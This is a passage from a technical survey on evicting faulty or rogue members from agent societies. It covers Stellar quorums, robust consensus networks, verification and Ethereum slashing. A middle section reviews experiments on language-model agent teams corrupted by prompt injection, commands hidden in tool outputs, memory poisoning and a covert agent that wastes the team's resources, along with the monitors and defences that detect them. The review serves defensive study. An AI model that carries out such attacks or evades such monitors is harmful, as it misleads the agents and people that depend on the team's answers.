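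The set {v6, v7, v8, v9, v10} is dispensable, although it contains half the network, because neither v5 nor the top tier relies on any of its members. The smaller set {v5, v6} is not dispensable, because v5 and v6 together make up one of v9's slices and can convince v9 of anything if both lie. If they only crashed, v9 could rely on v7 and v8 instead. The set fails the deletion test because removing v5 and v6 leaves only v9 in that slice, which makes v9 a quorum of its own with no member in common with the top tier. The smallest dispensable set that contains v5 and v6 also includes v9 and v10, the two members they could deceive.

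The test only calculates the effect of deleting members; it doesn't remove them. Deletion represents the worst case, in which the deleted members will sign whatever statement somebody needs. Members outside a dispensable set keep their guarantees even if nobody has noticed a problem inside it. The test may be too strict. Losa, Gafni and Mazières disproved the original paper's conjecture that this was the best possible way to decide which members are safe, and proposed a more general method.

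In 2019 three researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, analysed the slices that Stellar's members had actually chosen. They reported that the network would stop if it lost just two nodes, both run by the Stellar foundation. Mazières replied that this had been true when they submitted their paper, but that the configuration had since improved and no two nodes could now stop the network. He agreed that the network was highly centralised. He defended putting agreement ahead of progress, arguing that spending the same digital money twice is far worse than a delayed payment. Recovery is also easier than in a closed system, because any node's operator can drop an unreliable member from that node's slices without a vote.

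The KAIST researchers had measured fault tolerance by the number or percentage of nodes that could fail. Mazières designed the protocol, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but his objection to this measure is sound. He noted that by that standard the American banking system can't survive the loss of one institution out of 6,799, because a failure of the Federal Reserve's payment service would halt it. Ordinary banks, however, often fail without stopping the rest.

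### Staying connected and staying in agreement

The usual measure of a network's tolerance for losing agents is its connectivity, the smallest number of agents whose removal disconnects it. A network with connectivity k stays connected after any k − 1 removals. A star, in which every agent talks only to a central hub, has a connectivity of 1 because losing the hub isolates all the other agents, though it can lose any number of those outer agents and stay connected.

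Connectivity is less informative about a network in which rogue agents remain. Suppose a group of robots must agree on a speed, and each robot can talk only to its neighbours. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, study a rule that lets honest agents do this without identifying the liars. At each step, an agent discards the f highest of its neighbours' values that are above its own and the f lowest that are below it. If there are fewer than f values on one side, it discards all the values on that side. It then moves to a weighted average of its own value and the remaining values.

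For example, let f be 1, and let a robot with the value 10 have neighbours that report 8, 11, 12 and 90. It discards 8 and 90, then averages 10, 11 and 12 to get 11. The discarded 8 may have been honest, but the rule prevents any rogue from pushing the honest robots outside the range in which they started. At most f neighbours are lying, so any lie higher than every honest value is among the f highest values, which the robot discards. It discards any lie lower than every honest value for the same reason.

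The rule keeps the honest agents within a safe range on any network, but it doesn't always bring them to agreement. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight agents in two groups of four. Each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to two agents in the other. The network's connectivity is 5, so it stays connected after any four removals. If one group starts at 20, the other starts at 30 and f is 2, each agent sees exactly two values that differ from its own, treats both as extreme and discards them. The groups stay at 20 and 30 forever, even though no agent is lying.

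To reach agreement, a network must have agents that hear from enough others outside their own group. LeBlanc and colleagues call a network r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. Every r-robust network has a connectivity of at least r, but a network with a connectivity of r is not always r-robust. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) describes networks of n agents with a connectivity of n/2 that are only 1-robust.

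A (2f + 1)-robust network guarantees agreement if no honest agent has more than f rogue neighbours. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) adds that for every f there is a 2f-robust network in which the rule fails.

LeBlanc and colleagues also found an exact condition for a milder threat, in which the whole society has at most f rogues and each rogue tells all its neighbours the same thing. The rule then succeeds if and only if every pair of non-overlapping groups meets one of two requirements. Either every member of one group has at least f + 1 neighbours outside it, or at least f + 1 agents across the two groups have that many neighbours outside their own group. One such agent isn't enough to meet the second requirement, because it might be a rogue.

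As with quorums, evicting a rogue strengthens these guarantees, while evicting an honest agent can weaken them. Removing one agent takes away at most one neighbour from any other, so it lowers r by at most 1. A 5-robust network is safe with two rogues. If the coordinator evicts one of them, the network is still at least 4-robust, and the guarantee for the remaining rogue requires only 3-robustness. If the coordinator evicts an honest agent instead, the network may be only 4-robust, but the guarantee for two rogues still requires 5-robustness.

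Designers can't always measure how robust a network is. Zhang and colleagues prove that checking whether a given network is r-robust is coNP-complete for any r of 2 or more. They also show that the problem is less serious in large random networks, where r-connectivity and r-robustness appear at the same density of links. When each possible link exists with the same probability p, both appear as p passes roughly

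(ln n + (r − 1) ln ln n) / n.

For 1,000 agents and r = 3, the formula gives about 11 neighbours per agent, though it is exact only in the limit of very large networks. Connectivity is a poor guide when a society has tight clusters with few links between them, as it might if each company's agents talked mostly to each other. A designer who can choose the links can avoid the checking problem by building the network to a known pattern. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) gives patterns that achieve the greatest possible robustness with the fewest links.

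### Shutting out a neighbour

Network structure also determines whether members can exclude a rogue without a coordinator. *Decentralised Enforcement in Multiagent Networks* (Perreau de Pinninck Bas, 2010) studies ostracism among agents that reach one another through intermediaries. An agent needs others to carry its messages, so they can punish it by refusing. Each refusal makes it harder for the violator to interact with anybody. Perreau de Pinninck Bas prefers this to central enforcement, which can become a bottleneck, and reports that in experiments ostracism raised agents' average satisfaction with their interactions.

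The links that protect a society against removals also make ostracism harder. In the network of two groups of four, every agent has five neighbours, and all five must refuse to deal with it to silence it completely. If one neighbour keeps carrying its messages, whether as an accomplice or because it hasn't heard of the violation, the violator can still reach everybody else. In general, separating two agents that aren't direct neighbours requires as many intermediaries to refuse as there are independent paths between the two, and this number is at least the connectivity of the network.

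In a star, the hub can ostracise any outer agent by itself, but the outer agents can't ostracise the hub without losing contact with one another. This gives the hub the concentrated power that Perreau de Pinninck Bas wants to avoid. In a well-connected society, almost all of a violator's neighbours have to act on news of a violation, so designers who want peers to enforce the rules need a reliable way to spread that news.

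### Proving it for any number of agents

All these limits apply to a society of known size. Agents in an open society come and go, so the designer would like a proof that covers every size it might reach. The usual way to prove such properties automatically is model checking, in which a program explores every state the system can reach and looks for one that breaks the rule. This works for five agents or perhaps fifty, but the program can't check every possible number of agents.

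The problem is solved if there is a cutoff, a number of agents beyond which the answer no longer changes. If the cutoff is four, checking the small cases proves the property for four million agents as well. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) presents a technique for finding cutoffs and describes it as especially suitable for auctions and negotiations with any number of identical participants. It also notes that a cutoff may not exist.

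A cut-off is a number of agents above which a system's size no longer affects whether a property holds. Horn and Sangnier (2020) note in *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* that many systems have no cut-off, even for basic properties. For example, suppose each agent must exchange data with one partner and then stop. Everyone can finish if the number of agents is even but not if it is odd, so each arrival or eviction changes the answer, however large the society is.

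Whether a program can settle the question depends largely on how the agents interact. According to *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), which summarizes earlier results, the problem is decidable, meaning a program can always answer it, when agents act alone, all together, or together with all agents of their type. When a single agent can act jointly with the shared environment or with an agent of a different type, the answer depends on whether a cutoff exists. Taking a lock is a joint action of one agent and its environment, so many practical societies fall into this harder group.

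In those results the number of agents is unknown but doesn't change during a run. Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, let agents join and leave while the system is running, as eviction requires. They prove that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can give a correct answer in finite time for every such society and every property. They identify one class of open societies for which the problem is decidable, give a partial procedure for another, and implement both methods in an open-source tool, MCMAS-OP. *Finite Abstractions for the Verification of Epistemic Properties in Open Multi-Agent Systems* shows that, under specific conditions, a finite model can represent an open society exactly.

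Undecidability rules out a universal checker, but people can still prove properties of a particular society. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved by hand that their traffic law prevents collisions for any number of robots up to a limit set by the grid, and the bound n ≥ 3f + 1 holds for every n. A designer without such a proof can instead limit the number of members and evictions. With ten named members and at most three evictions, there are 176 possible memberships. If each agent has finitely many states, a model checker can in principle check all 176, including an eviction at every possible moment.

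## What happens when agents are removed from teams of language models?

To prove something about a society of agents, researchers need a list of the moves each agent can make. Nobody can write such a list for a language model, which may say almost anything, so researchers run experiments instead. They build a small team, corrupt some of its agents, apply a defence and count how many of the others go wrong.

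### The usual experiment

In *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a typical team has eight agents, three of them malicious. Every agent answers the same question, then reads the answers of the agents it is linked to and may revise its own. After about three rounds, the majority's answer counts as the team's. The links form a chain, a tree, a star around one hub, or a random network.

The experimenters corrupt agents in several ways. In a prompt injection, they instruct an agent to argue for a wrong answer. In a tool attack, they hide a command in a tool's output, for example to call a different tool. In a memory attack, they put false entries in the agent's stored information.

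The attack success rate is usually the share of agents that give a wrong answer or carry out the attacker's command. Most of the papers also report how often the majority gets the task right. On a quiz question, an honest mistake counts as a success for the attack, so the rate would rarely be zero even in a team without attackers. The rate also doesn't measure attacks that only waste resources. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that poses as a careful colleague and keeps demanding further checks, so that the team uses far more resources to reach the same answer. Shi and colleagues define the rate per question instead of per agent, so their figures are not directly comparable with the others.

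### What each defence does with a suspect

*G-Safeguard* (2025) describes a light form of isolation that deletes a suspect agent's outgoing links. The agent can still read messages but can't influence other agents. BlindGuard, by Miao and colleagues, cuts both incoming and outgoing links.

Xie and colleagues propose a defence called AgentXposed, which questions agents using a personality model and an interrogation technique. It then either removes the suspect from the team (Kick mode) or keeps it there and sends it messages meant to steer it back to its assigned role (Guide mode).

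*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removes a suspected agent and immediately puts a copy of the least suspicious agent in its place, so the connections in the network stay the same. A separate language model then rewrites the replies of honest agents that the attackers have misled.

*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records each agent's messages, memory and tool outputs in every round, and traces suspicious answers back to the earliest corrupted step. It repairs that step by suppressing the injected instruction, cleaning the memory, calling the tool again or having the agent write a new answer. It then reruns every later step that depended on the corrupted one.

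SAIGuard checks messages before the recipients act on them. A neural network estimates how a message would change the state of each agent and of the whole team, and SAIGuard intervenes if the estimated change differs too much from normal traffic. It blocks harmful messages from outside. If an attacker has altered a message between two honest agents, SAIGuard discards it and asks the sender to write it again.

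PropGuard has to read and edit an agent's memory, and SAIGuard replaces malicious instructions with harmless ones. A society usually doesn't have that much access to an agent that somebody else built, so it may only be able to filter the agent's messages, cut its links or replace it.

### When expulsion did worse than no defence

Zhou and colleagues compared several defences on random networks. They tested prompt injection with common-sense questions (CSQA), exam questions (MMLU) and school maths problems (GSM8K), and also tested one tool attack and one memory attack. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent after three rounds. In each cell, the first figure is for agents on GPT-4o-mini and the second for agents on Qwen3-235B. AgentSafe, one of the defences, controls access to data and checks agents' identities but doesn't remove any agents.

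| Defence | CSQA | MMLU | GSM8K | Tool attack | Memory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 / 79.3 | 41.0 / 58.3 | 18.0 / 11.0 | 67.5 / 14.3 | 38.3 / 44.0 |
| AgentXposed, Kick | 49.0 / 78.0 | 40.7 / 60.0 | 35.7 / 10.7 | 50.3 / 7.7 | 25.3 / 44.0 |
| AgentXposed, Guide | 55.3 / 77.0 | 42.0 / 56.7 | 26.7 / 7.3 | 49.0 / 5.0 | 27.0 / 46.0 |
| AgentSafe | 55.6 / 75.8 | 35.4 / 64.2 | 31.3 / 10.3 | 12.0 / 0.3 | 24.3 / 47.7 |
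| G-Safeguard | 31.7 / 26.3 | 17.5 / 22.7 | 6.7 / 3.3 | 13.1 / 7.3 | 18.0 / 13.3 |
| INFA-Guard | 23.3 / 13.4 | 15.0 / 20.0 | 6.7 / 3.3 | 2.1 / 3.7 | 6.1 / 8.7 |

On the maths problems with GPT-4o-mini, Kick roughly doubled the attack success rate, from 18.0 to 35.7 per cent, and the share of problems that the majority solved fell from 81.7 to 65.0 per cent. With G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard, the attack success rate was 6.7 per cent after every round, the same as the undefended team's starting rate, so the wrong answers never spread. With Qwen3, Kick made almost no difference on the same problems.

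Expulsion can't fully explain the harm. Guide uses the same detector as Kick and expels nobody, yet it also raised the rate, to 26.7 per cent. AgentSafe raised it to 31.3 per cent. But G-Safeguard silences its suspects completely and had the joint best result, so silencing agents did no visible harm when the detector chose them well.

A poor detector would explain much of this pattern. If a team of eight has three attackers and the coordinator expels two honest agents by mistake, the attackers make up half of the remaining team. Guiding an honest agent by mistake should do less damage, because that agent can still vote. This fits the nine-percentage-point gap between Kick and Guide. The explanation is unconfirmed, though, because Zhou and colleagues don't report how often AgentXposed accused the wrong agent.

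The questioning itself may also do harm on maths problems. When Yan and colleagues tested the Kick mode on harder problems, the attack success rate was between 36 and 43 per cent, depending on the network, compared with 23 to 27 per cent without a defence. But two other defences did about as badly, even though they don't remove agents. Challenger has agents question each other's answers, and Inspector adds an agent that reviews and corrects messages. Perhaps the extra discussion leads some agents to abandon correct answers.

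These comparisons also favour the methods of the researchers who ran them. Zhou and colleagues took their attack prompts from G-Safeguard, and both G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard learn from labelled attacks. Xie and colleagues designed AgentXposed for attackers that hide their intentions. In Zhou and colleagues' test, INFA-Guard reduced the success rate of tool attacks on GPT-4o-mini agents to 2.1 per cent. When Yan and colleagues tested INFA-Guard on random networks with the same model, the rate was 17.7 per cent, although their undefended team was less vulnerable than Zhou and colleagues'. On maths problems in a tree network, Yan and colleagues' team with INFA-Guard did slightly worse than their undefended one.

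Zhou and colleagues say that INFA-Guard had the lowest attack success rate in every scenario, but their own table shows a lower rate for AgentSafe on tool attacks with Qwen3. The tests are also small. Most whole-task scores are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests about 60 questions per test. Kick's drop on the maths problems would then be ten questions, which is enough to take seriously but not to establish a general rule.

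### Agents that repeat the lie

Removing an attacker doesn't correct the agents it has already misled. Zhou and colleagues call these agents infected, and define them as agents that were not attacked themselves, gave an acceptable answer at the start and gave a bad one in a later round. This definition also includes honest agents that make a mistake without the attackers' influence, so it may slightly overstate the attackers' effect.

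Zhou and colleagues tested whether infection matters by letting attackers act for one round. Some teams then dealt only with the attackers, while others also dealt with the infected agents. When the infected agents remained, the attack success rate after three rounds was 11 per cent higher for the memory attack and 30 per cent higher for the tool attack. A coordinator that expels only the source therefore leaves part of the attack in place.

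Infection also helps a sentinel find its source. An agent that suddenly adopts a false answer probably heard it from a neighbour, so INFA-Guard searches the neighbourhood for the source. It treats a suspected infection as a false alarm if the agent has no suspicious neighbours, is far from any known attacker and isn't getting worse.

INFA-Guard's method of correcting infected agents gives it an advantage that has little to do with removal. GPT-4o rewrites their replies and is instructed to give the correct answer. Because GPT-4o is stronger than GPT-4o-mini, some of the improvement in the GPT-4o-mini teams may come from a better model answering the questions. When Zhou and colleagues removed the replacement and rewriting step, apparently leaving only the cutting of links, the attack success rate rose to 12.9 per cent and the majority's success rate fell to 86.5 per cent. No other component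 made as much difference.

In one of Yan and colleagues' case studies, eight agents discussed a question about a logical fallacy, to which the correct answer was A. Three of them had instructions to argue for D. The other five began with A, but the infection spread until all eight agreed on D. PropGuard found the attackers' first messages, had those answers rewritten and reran the later rounds, and the team then chose A.

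In a second case, a memory attack, the three agents that PropGuard first flagged were all honest. Its search from those three still found all the attackers, along with one innocent agent. PropGuard cleaned the attackers' memories and had the innocent agent write a new answer, and the team got the question right. If PropGuard had expelled agents instead, the same error would have removed an honest member. Yan and colleagues chose both cases to illustrate their method, so the cases don't show how often it recovers this way. Both cases also involved only text, so the agents caused no outside effects that a rerun couldn't undo.

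### What isolation costs the team

Shi and colleagues' results give little support to their argument that isolating agents harms a team by interrupting the flow of information, especially when the suspect has a central position. They tested four kinds of attack on four network layouts, 16 settings in all, and measured accuracy as the share of tasks in which at least half of the agents were right. With G-Safeguard, accuracy was higher than without a defence in all 16 settings. With BlindGuard, it was lower in one, by 0.3 percentage points.

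The clearest sign that isolating agents can lower a team's accuracy comes from XG-Guard, a related defence that also isolates suspects. In one test, attackers altered messages in transit through a star network. XG-Guard reduced the attack success rate from 7.2 to 0.3 per cent, but accuracy fell from 85.1 to 82.5 per cent. The sender is innocent in this kind of attack, so isolating it removes a good agent from the team, and the attack was doing too little damage for blocking it to make up for that loss. However, a drop of this size in one of 16 settings could also be chance.

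Averaged over all the settings, accuracy was 63.8 per cent without a defence, 76.1 per cent with BlindGuard, 79.5 per cent with G-Safeguard and 89.8 per cent with SAIGuard. The ten-point gap between G-Safeguard and SAIGuard doesn't measure how much accuracy a team loses through isolation either. SAIGuard replaces the malicious instructions it detects, so an agent that would have been an attacker can become an honest voter, and it stops messages before they infect other agents. Measuring the loss from isolation alone would require running these defences on a team without attackers, where every cut link is a mistake. Shi and colleagues report no such test.

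Yan and colleagues made a better comparison. They kept PropGuard's detection but replaced its repairs with direct pruning, which cuts out the suspicious parts of the interaction. The table shows how often the majority succeeded on random networks, in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | Detection and pruning | Detection, repair and rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (CSQA) | 55.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
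| Tool attack | 51.7 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| Memory attack | 53.3 | 85.0 | 93.3 |

Pruning produced most of the improvement, and repair added another 6.6 to 10 percentage points. If each test had 60 questions, that is four to six more correct answers. Part of this gain comes from correcting infected agents, so losing the pruned contributions must have lowered scores by less than the full gain.

The experiment's design helps explain why isolating agents seems to do so little harm. Every agent has the whole question and can answer it alone, so an agent that loses its links loses only advice. Cutting out an agent in the middle of a chain separates the two ends, but in Yan and colleagues' test, G-Safeguard's success rate on the common-sense questions was about the same in every layout, between 73.3 and 75.0 per cent. Isolation would probably do more harm in a team where each agent held a different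 part of the information.

### Intervening before the failure

Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025), in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, studied a team of two agents playing a detective game. One agent, the Accuser, has a description of the culprit but knows nothing about the suspects. The other, Intel, has descriptions of ten suspects but doesn't know which of them is guilty. The Accuser asks questions and may name a suspect at any time, which ends the game. If either agent were expelled, the other could only guess who the culprit was.

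The rogue agents in this study are confused, not malicious. A language model produces each word by assigning probabilities to the possible next words, and when it is unsure, the probabilities are spread over many options. Barbi and colleagues measured this spread at the points where an agent mentioned a suspect. They trained a simple classifier to estimate how likely the game was to end in success, based on these measurements and the number of turns played. If the estimate fell below a threshold, the system restarted the game before the agent could act.

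One restart raised the share of games won by 6.1 percentage points with GPT-4o, 10.6 with Llama-3.1-70B and 10.3 with Qwen-2.5-72B. Allowing a second restart increased the average gain from 9.0 to 11.8 points. In another version, all the agents could make accusations and each held different clues about the culprit. The gains were smaller, between 4.1 and 7.0 points, and a second restart didn't help. Any second attempt gives a team another chance to win, but according to Barbi and colleagues, the gains depended on a good monitor as well as the intervention.

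Barbi and colleagues also tested a fishing game in which agents share a stock of fish that doubles each round, up to its original size. Caught fish can't be put back, so the system restarted only the last discussion. In the published version, they report gains of up to 17.4 per cent in the detective game, 20 per cent in the fishing game and 2.5 per cent on code generation. The fishing result comes from a test set of only 20 games.

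This method suits a team that can't spare a faulty agent, because it keeps the agent and gives it another chance. It is less suitable for policing unfamiliar agents, because the monitor needs the probabilities behind an agent's words, which an outside developer may not reveal, and a malicious agent can be certain of the false answer it intends to give. The classifier also needs examples of success to learn from. Two of the models Barbi and colleagues considered for the fishing game failed almost every time, so the researchers could not train a monitor for either.

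### Larger teams, newer models and specialised roles

These defences seem to keep working in larger teams. Zhou and colleagues applied INFA-Guard to teams of 20 and 50 agents without retraining it. After three rounds, the attack success rate was 9.1 per cent in the team of 20, compared with 20.9 per cent without a defence. In the team of 50, it was 9.2 per cent, compared with 17.3 per cent. Shi and colleagues tested teams of up to 80 agents, and SAIGuard still had the lowest attack success rate of the methods they compared.

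There is less evidence about stronger models. The 2026 studies mostly used GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024. The strongest other models they tested were Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, and none tested the leading commercial models of 2026. Stronger models may not be better at resisting malicious agents. Without a defence, tool attacks succeeded 14.3 per cent of the time against teams running on Qwen3-235B, compared with 67.5 per cent against GPT-4o-mini teams. But the Qwen3-235B teams were more easily talked into wrong answers on common-sense questions, with a success rate of 79.3 per cent compared with 59.3 per cent.

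The largest gap in the evidence is about removing agents with specialised roles. Xie and colleagues describe teams in which a coordinator divides a task among experts and combines their results. Expelling the coordinator would stop the work, whereas a team of eight agents that all answer the same quiz question loses one vote when it expels a member.

Replacing an agent isn't automatically better than removing it in a specialised team. INFA-Guard copies the model, role, memory and tools of a trusted agent into the suspect's position. This adds another honest vote if the agents are interchangeable voters, but in the purchasing society it could replace a corrupt buyer with a second payer. Every position in the network would then be filled, but no agent would place the orders.

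## What does Ethereum's automatic removal of violators show?

The experiments on language models removed a few agents from teams of eight. Ethereum, a public blockchain, fines and evicts members of a far larger society. These members are validators, programs that lock up a deposit and vote on what enters a shared ledger. CryptoNinjas' *Ethereum Validator Exit Queue Hits 439K ETH After DeFi Exploit Sparks Rush*, a news report from spring 2026, reported more than 900,000 validators, with deposits of about 38.6 million ETH (ether, the network's currency).

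Ethereum is a large working test of automated eviction because its protocol fines and ejects validators that break the rules, with no coordinator deciding each case. Validators follow fixed rules and are not AI agents, but they belong to many owners who have no reason to trust one another.

Each validator votes once per epoch (6.4 minutes), and its vote is weighted by its deposit. Each epoch has a checkpoint in the ledger. After two rounds of votes by validators holding at least two thirds of all deposits, the checkpoint becomes final, meaning the protocol treats everything up to it as settled.

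### Offences that prove themselves

Ethereum slashes a validator, which means that it fines and ejects it, only for contradicting itself. A validator can do this in three ways:

- It proposes two different blocks for the same place in the ledger.
- It casts two different votes for the same target checkpoint.
- It casts one vote that "surrounds" another.

The third offence is casting two votes, one of which surrounds the other. Each vote links a source checkpoint, which the validator accepts as approved, to a later target checkpoint. A vote linking checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 8 surrounds a vote linking 5 to 6, and it could support a rival ledger in which checkpoints 5 and 6 never won approval.

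Every vote carries the validator's digital signature. Anyone who finds two contradictory votes from the same validator can pass them to the validator proposing the next block, and that validator then includes them in the block as evidence. The other validators check the signatures and compare the votes, so nobody has to judge what the offender intended. The test for comparing votes takes up two lines of code in eth2book's *Part 3*, a commentary on the specification.

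This nearly eliminates false convictions, because nobody can produce the evidence without the validator's private key. But a slashing proves only that one key signed both votes. A stolen key or a software bug can still get an honest owner's validator ejected.

Most misconduct by AI agents leaves no such proof. When the buyer in the purchasing society steers orders to a favoured supplier, every order is genuine and none contradicts another. The violation lies in the buyer's reasons, which no signed message records. The same text may be a prompt injection in one conversation and a harmless quotation in another. A society of AI agents could copy Ethereum's method for the few offences it can define as a contradiction between signed messages, such as promising the same goods to two customers. Even Ethereum can't prove why a validator missed a vote, so it deducts a small amount for each missed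 vote instead of slashing.

Proof of this kind also doesn't guarantee that somebody finds every offence. One academic paper claimed to have found a handful that went unpunished. *Contract Enforcement and Decentralized Consensus*, a rebuttal with the same title as the paper, reports that its writer and others could not verify the claim, and uses data from the ledger to dispute one of the alleged cases.

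Ethereum's code allots seven eighths of the reward for a report to the whistleblower and the rest to the block's proposer, but in practice the proposer gets all of it. According to eth2book's *Part 2*, paying the finder separately would be pointless because a proposer could easily copy somebody else's report. Ethereum therefore relies on volunteers to search for contradictions. Alechina and colleagues had to pay members to check posts because each post needed its own checker, but one honest volunteer can watch all of Ethereum because everybody accepts the evidence.

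### A small fine for one, everything for many

The Electra upgrade of 2025 set the amounts now in force. The next major upgrade, Glamsterdam, had no date for the main network in late November 2026, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026). The table gives the values from Ethereum's specification, *Electra*.

| Rule | Value in force |
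|---|---|
| Smallest deposit for a new validator | 32 ETH |
| Largest deposit that counts | 2,048 ETH |
| First fine | 1/4,096 of the deposit |
| Reward for reporting | 1/4,096 of the offender's deposit |
| Extra fine | Three times the share of all deposits slashed in the same period, up to the whole deposit |
| Minimum lock on a slashed deposit | 8,192 epochs, about 36 days |
| Limit on exits | 128 to 256 ETH per epoch, depending on total deposits |

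The first fine on a deposit of 32 ETH is about 0.008 ETH. Before the Electra upgrade it was 1 ETH, according to Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum*. Electra also raised the largest deposit that counts from 32 to 2,048 ETH, and at the old rate a validator with 2,048 ETH would have lost 64 ETH for a single mistake. The first fine now equals the reward for reporting a violation, so an owner who uses one of their validators to report another gets that fine back.

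The extra fine is the serious one. If B is the offender's deposit, S the total deposits of validators slashed within 18 days before or after it, and T all deposits, the extra fine is

min(B, 3SB/T).

If validators holding 1 per cent of all deposits offend together, each loses a further 3 per cent of its own deposit. If they hold a third, they lose everything. The factor is three because two contradictory checkpoints can each collect two thirds of the votes only if validators holding at least a third of the deposits vote for both. Deposits totalled 36 million ETH in late 2025, so such an attack would have cost the attackers at least 12 million ETH.

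Ethereum's sanctions grow with the number of other validators caught at about the same time, whereas Pathak and Jain's grow with an agent's own record of violations. Ethereum's approach makes sense because a first offence already ends a validator's membership. But the formula penalises a shared fault as heavily as an attack. If a software bug made validators with 10 per cent of the deposits sign twice, each would lose 30 per cent of its deposit.

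The protocol charges the extra fine 18 days after the slashing, so that it can count offenders slashed both before and after this one. Until the lock ends, it treats the validator as absent, even if the validator votes, and deducts the usual amount for every missed vote. eth2book estimates these deductions at about 0.08 ETH for a 32 ETH deposit, assuming 500,000 validators. For an isolated offender, that is ten times the first fine.

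Removal also leaves a small gap in the ledger. The protocol schedules in advance which validator will propose each block, and it doesn't reassign a slashed validator's turns because other validators rely on the schedule. Any block the offender proposes is invalid, so that turn adds nothing to the ledger. Ethereum's *Gloas*, the draft specification for part of Glamsterdam, would stop the protocol from choosing slashed validators for new turns.

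### Who gets slashed

Almost everyone Ethereum has slashed seems to have been careless, not hostile. According to eth2book, every case but one appears to have come from an operator who ran the same validator keys on two machines, perhaps to keep the validator online if one machine failed. The exception was an attack on a relay, a service that passes blocks to proposers.

The usual violation therefore comes from a badly managed backup. If an operator starts the backup before the original has stopped, two agents hold the same authority, like two buyers sharing the purchasing society's account.

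On 10 September 2025 the protocol slashed 40 validators, one at first and 39 more about an hour and a half later. All of them used the software of SSV Network, which lets several operators run one validator together. SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025) blames the handling of keys outside its software and advises owners to keep each key in a single trusted environment. SSV Network has an interest in that finding, but EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025) also attributes the slashings to operator error. The 39 belonged to Ankr, a company that runs validators for others. According to SSV Network, Ankr shut down the affected operators 28 minutes after the second set of slashings began to show. People had to shut them down because ejecting one validator doesn't stop the faulty setup behind it from getting others slashed.

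CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* reported that one validator lost 0.3 ETH, and estimated that the group might have lost more than $52,000. If every deposit was 32 ETH, that estimate is far too high. The first fines would total 0.31 ETH for all 40 validators, and the extra fine would be about 0.003 ETH each. A single validator would have needed a deposit of about 1,200 ETH to be fined 0.3 ETH.

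The record fits the view that heavy penalties deter attacks but can't confirm it, because few people could assemble the third of all deposits needed to finalise two ledgers, even if there were no fine. Penalties don't prevent every accident, since some operators still run duplicate keys even though they lose money and gain nothing by it.

### Why nobody may leave quickly

Every validator that leaves, whether by choice or after a slashing, has to queue. At the present level of deposits, at most 256 ETH can leave per epoch, or 57,600 ETH a day, so a third of the deposits would take about seven months to leave.

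*Dynamic Exit Churn Limit Using Historical Unused Capacity*, a proposal to relax the limit on how quickly validators can exit, uses a hypothetical attack to explain why the limit exists. In it, attackers with a third of the deposits split the honest validators into two equal groups. They finalise a payment with one group and secretly finalise a contradictory ledger with the other. If they could withdraw their deposits before revealing the second ledger, there would be nothing left to slash. For this reason, even a validator that leaves without a queue can still be slashed for about 27 hours after its exit.

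The limit also keeps the list of members from changing faster than everyone can follow. A computer that has been offline knows only an old list, and if most of those members have since left, their votes no longer have deposits behind them. D'Amato and Elowsson (2025), in *EIP-8061*, calculate that under the present limits the worst possible turnover would take about 15.7 days to reduce the safety margin by 10 per cent of all deposits. A computer that has been away for longer should first obtain a recent checkpoint from a source it trusts. Because Ethereum's list changes all the time, the protocol limits the speed of change instead of having members approve each version.

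The exit queue mostly delays honest members. In 2025 the wait grew to more than 40 days after Kiln, a company that runs validators, withdrew all of its validators at once. After a theft elsewhere in the Ethereum economy in spring 2026, about 439,000 ETH was queued to leave, and the wait exceeded seven days.

In the autumn, MetaMask, a maker of digital wallets, found that rewards from its validators were going to an unexpected address, and it began withdrawing thousands of validators as a precaution (Jones, 2026, *MetaMask Starts Ethereum Validator Exits After Staking Incident*). By 6 October the queue held more than $2 billion (Thompson, 2026, *Ethereum's $2B Validator Exit Queue Tests Staking Liquidity*). At that day's price of about $2,700 per ETH, the wait was roughly 13 days. A rule that stops guilty validators from escaping also stops owners from quickly withdrawing validators that someone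 may have tampered with.

D'Amato and Elowsson propose raising the limit to about 1,100 ETH per epoch and letting departing validators use spare capacity in another queue, which would make exits up to seven times faster. The safe period for an offline computer would fall to about seven days. The proposal is part of the Gloas draft.

### Shrinking the votes of the absent

Ethereum can't make anything final while validators holding more than a third of the deposits are absent. Slashing doesn't help, because absence isn't an offence. After four epochs (about 26 minutes) without a final checkpoint, the protocol starts an inactivity leak, as *A Game-Theoretic Approach to the Study of Blockchain's Robustness* (2024) explains. The leak reduces absent validators' deposits, and therefore their share of the vote, until the validators still present have two thirds of the vote.

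The protocol keeps an inactivity score for each validator. The score rises by 4 in every epoch in which the validator fails to vote correctly and on time, and falls by 1 when it succeeds, though never below zero. Outside a leak every score also falls by 16 per epoch. A validator with an unreliable connection that misses one vote in five thus keeps its score roughly level. One that stays away loses

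tB / 2²⁴

in each epoch, where t is the number of epochs since the last final checkpoint and B is its remaining deposit. The divisor comes from Ethereum's *Bellatrix*. Because t grows, the losses speed up. After t epochs the validator has kept a fraction of about e^(−t²/2²⁵) of its deposit, so it loses only 0.15 per cent in the first day but a quarter in two weeks.

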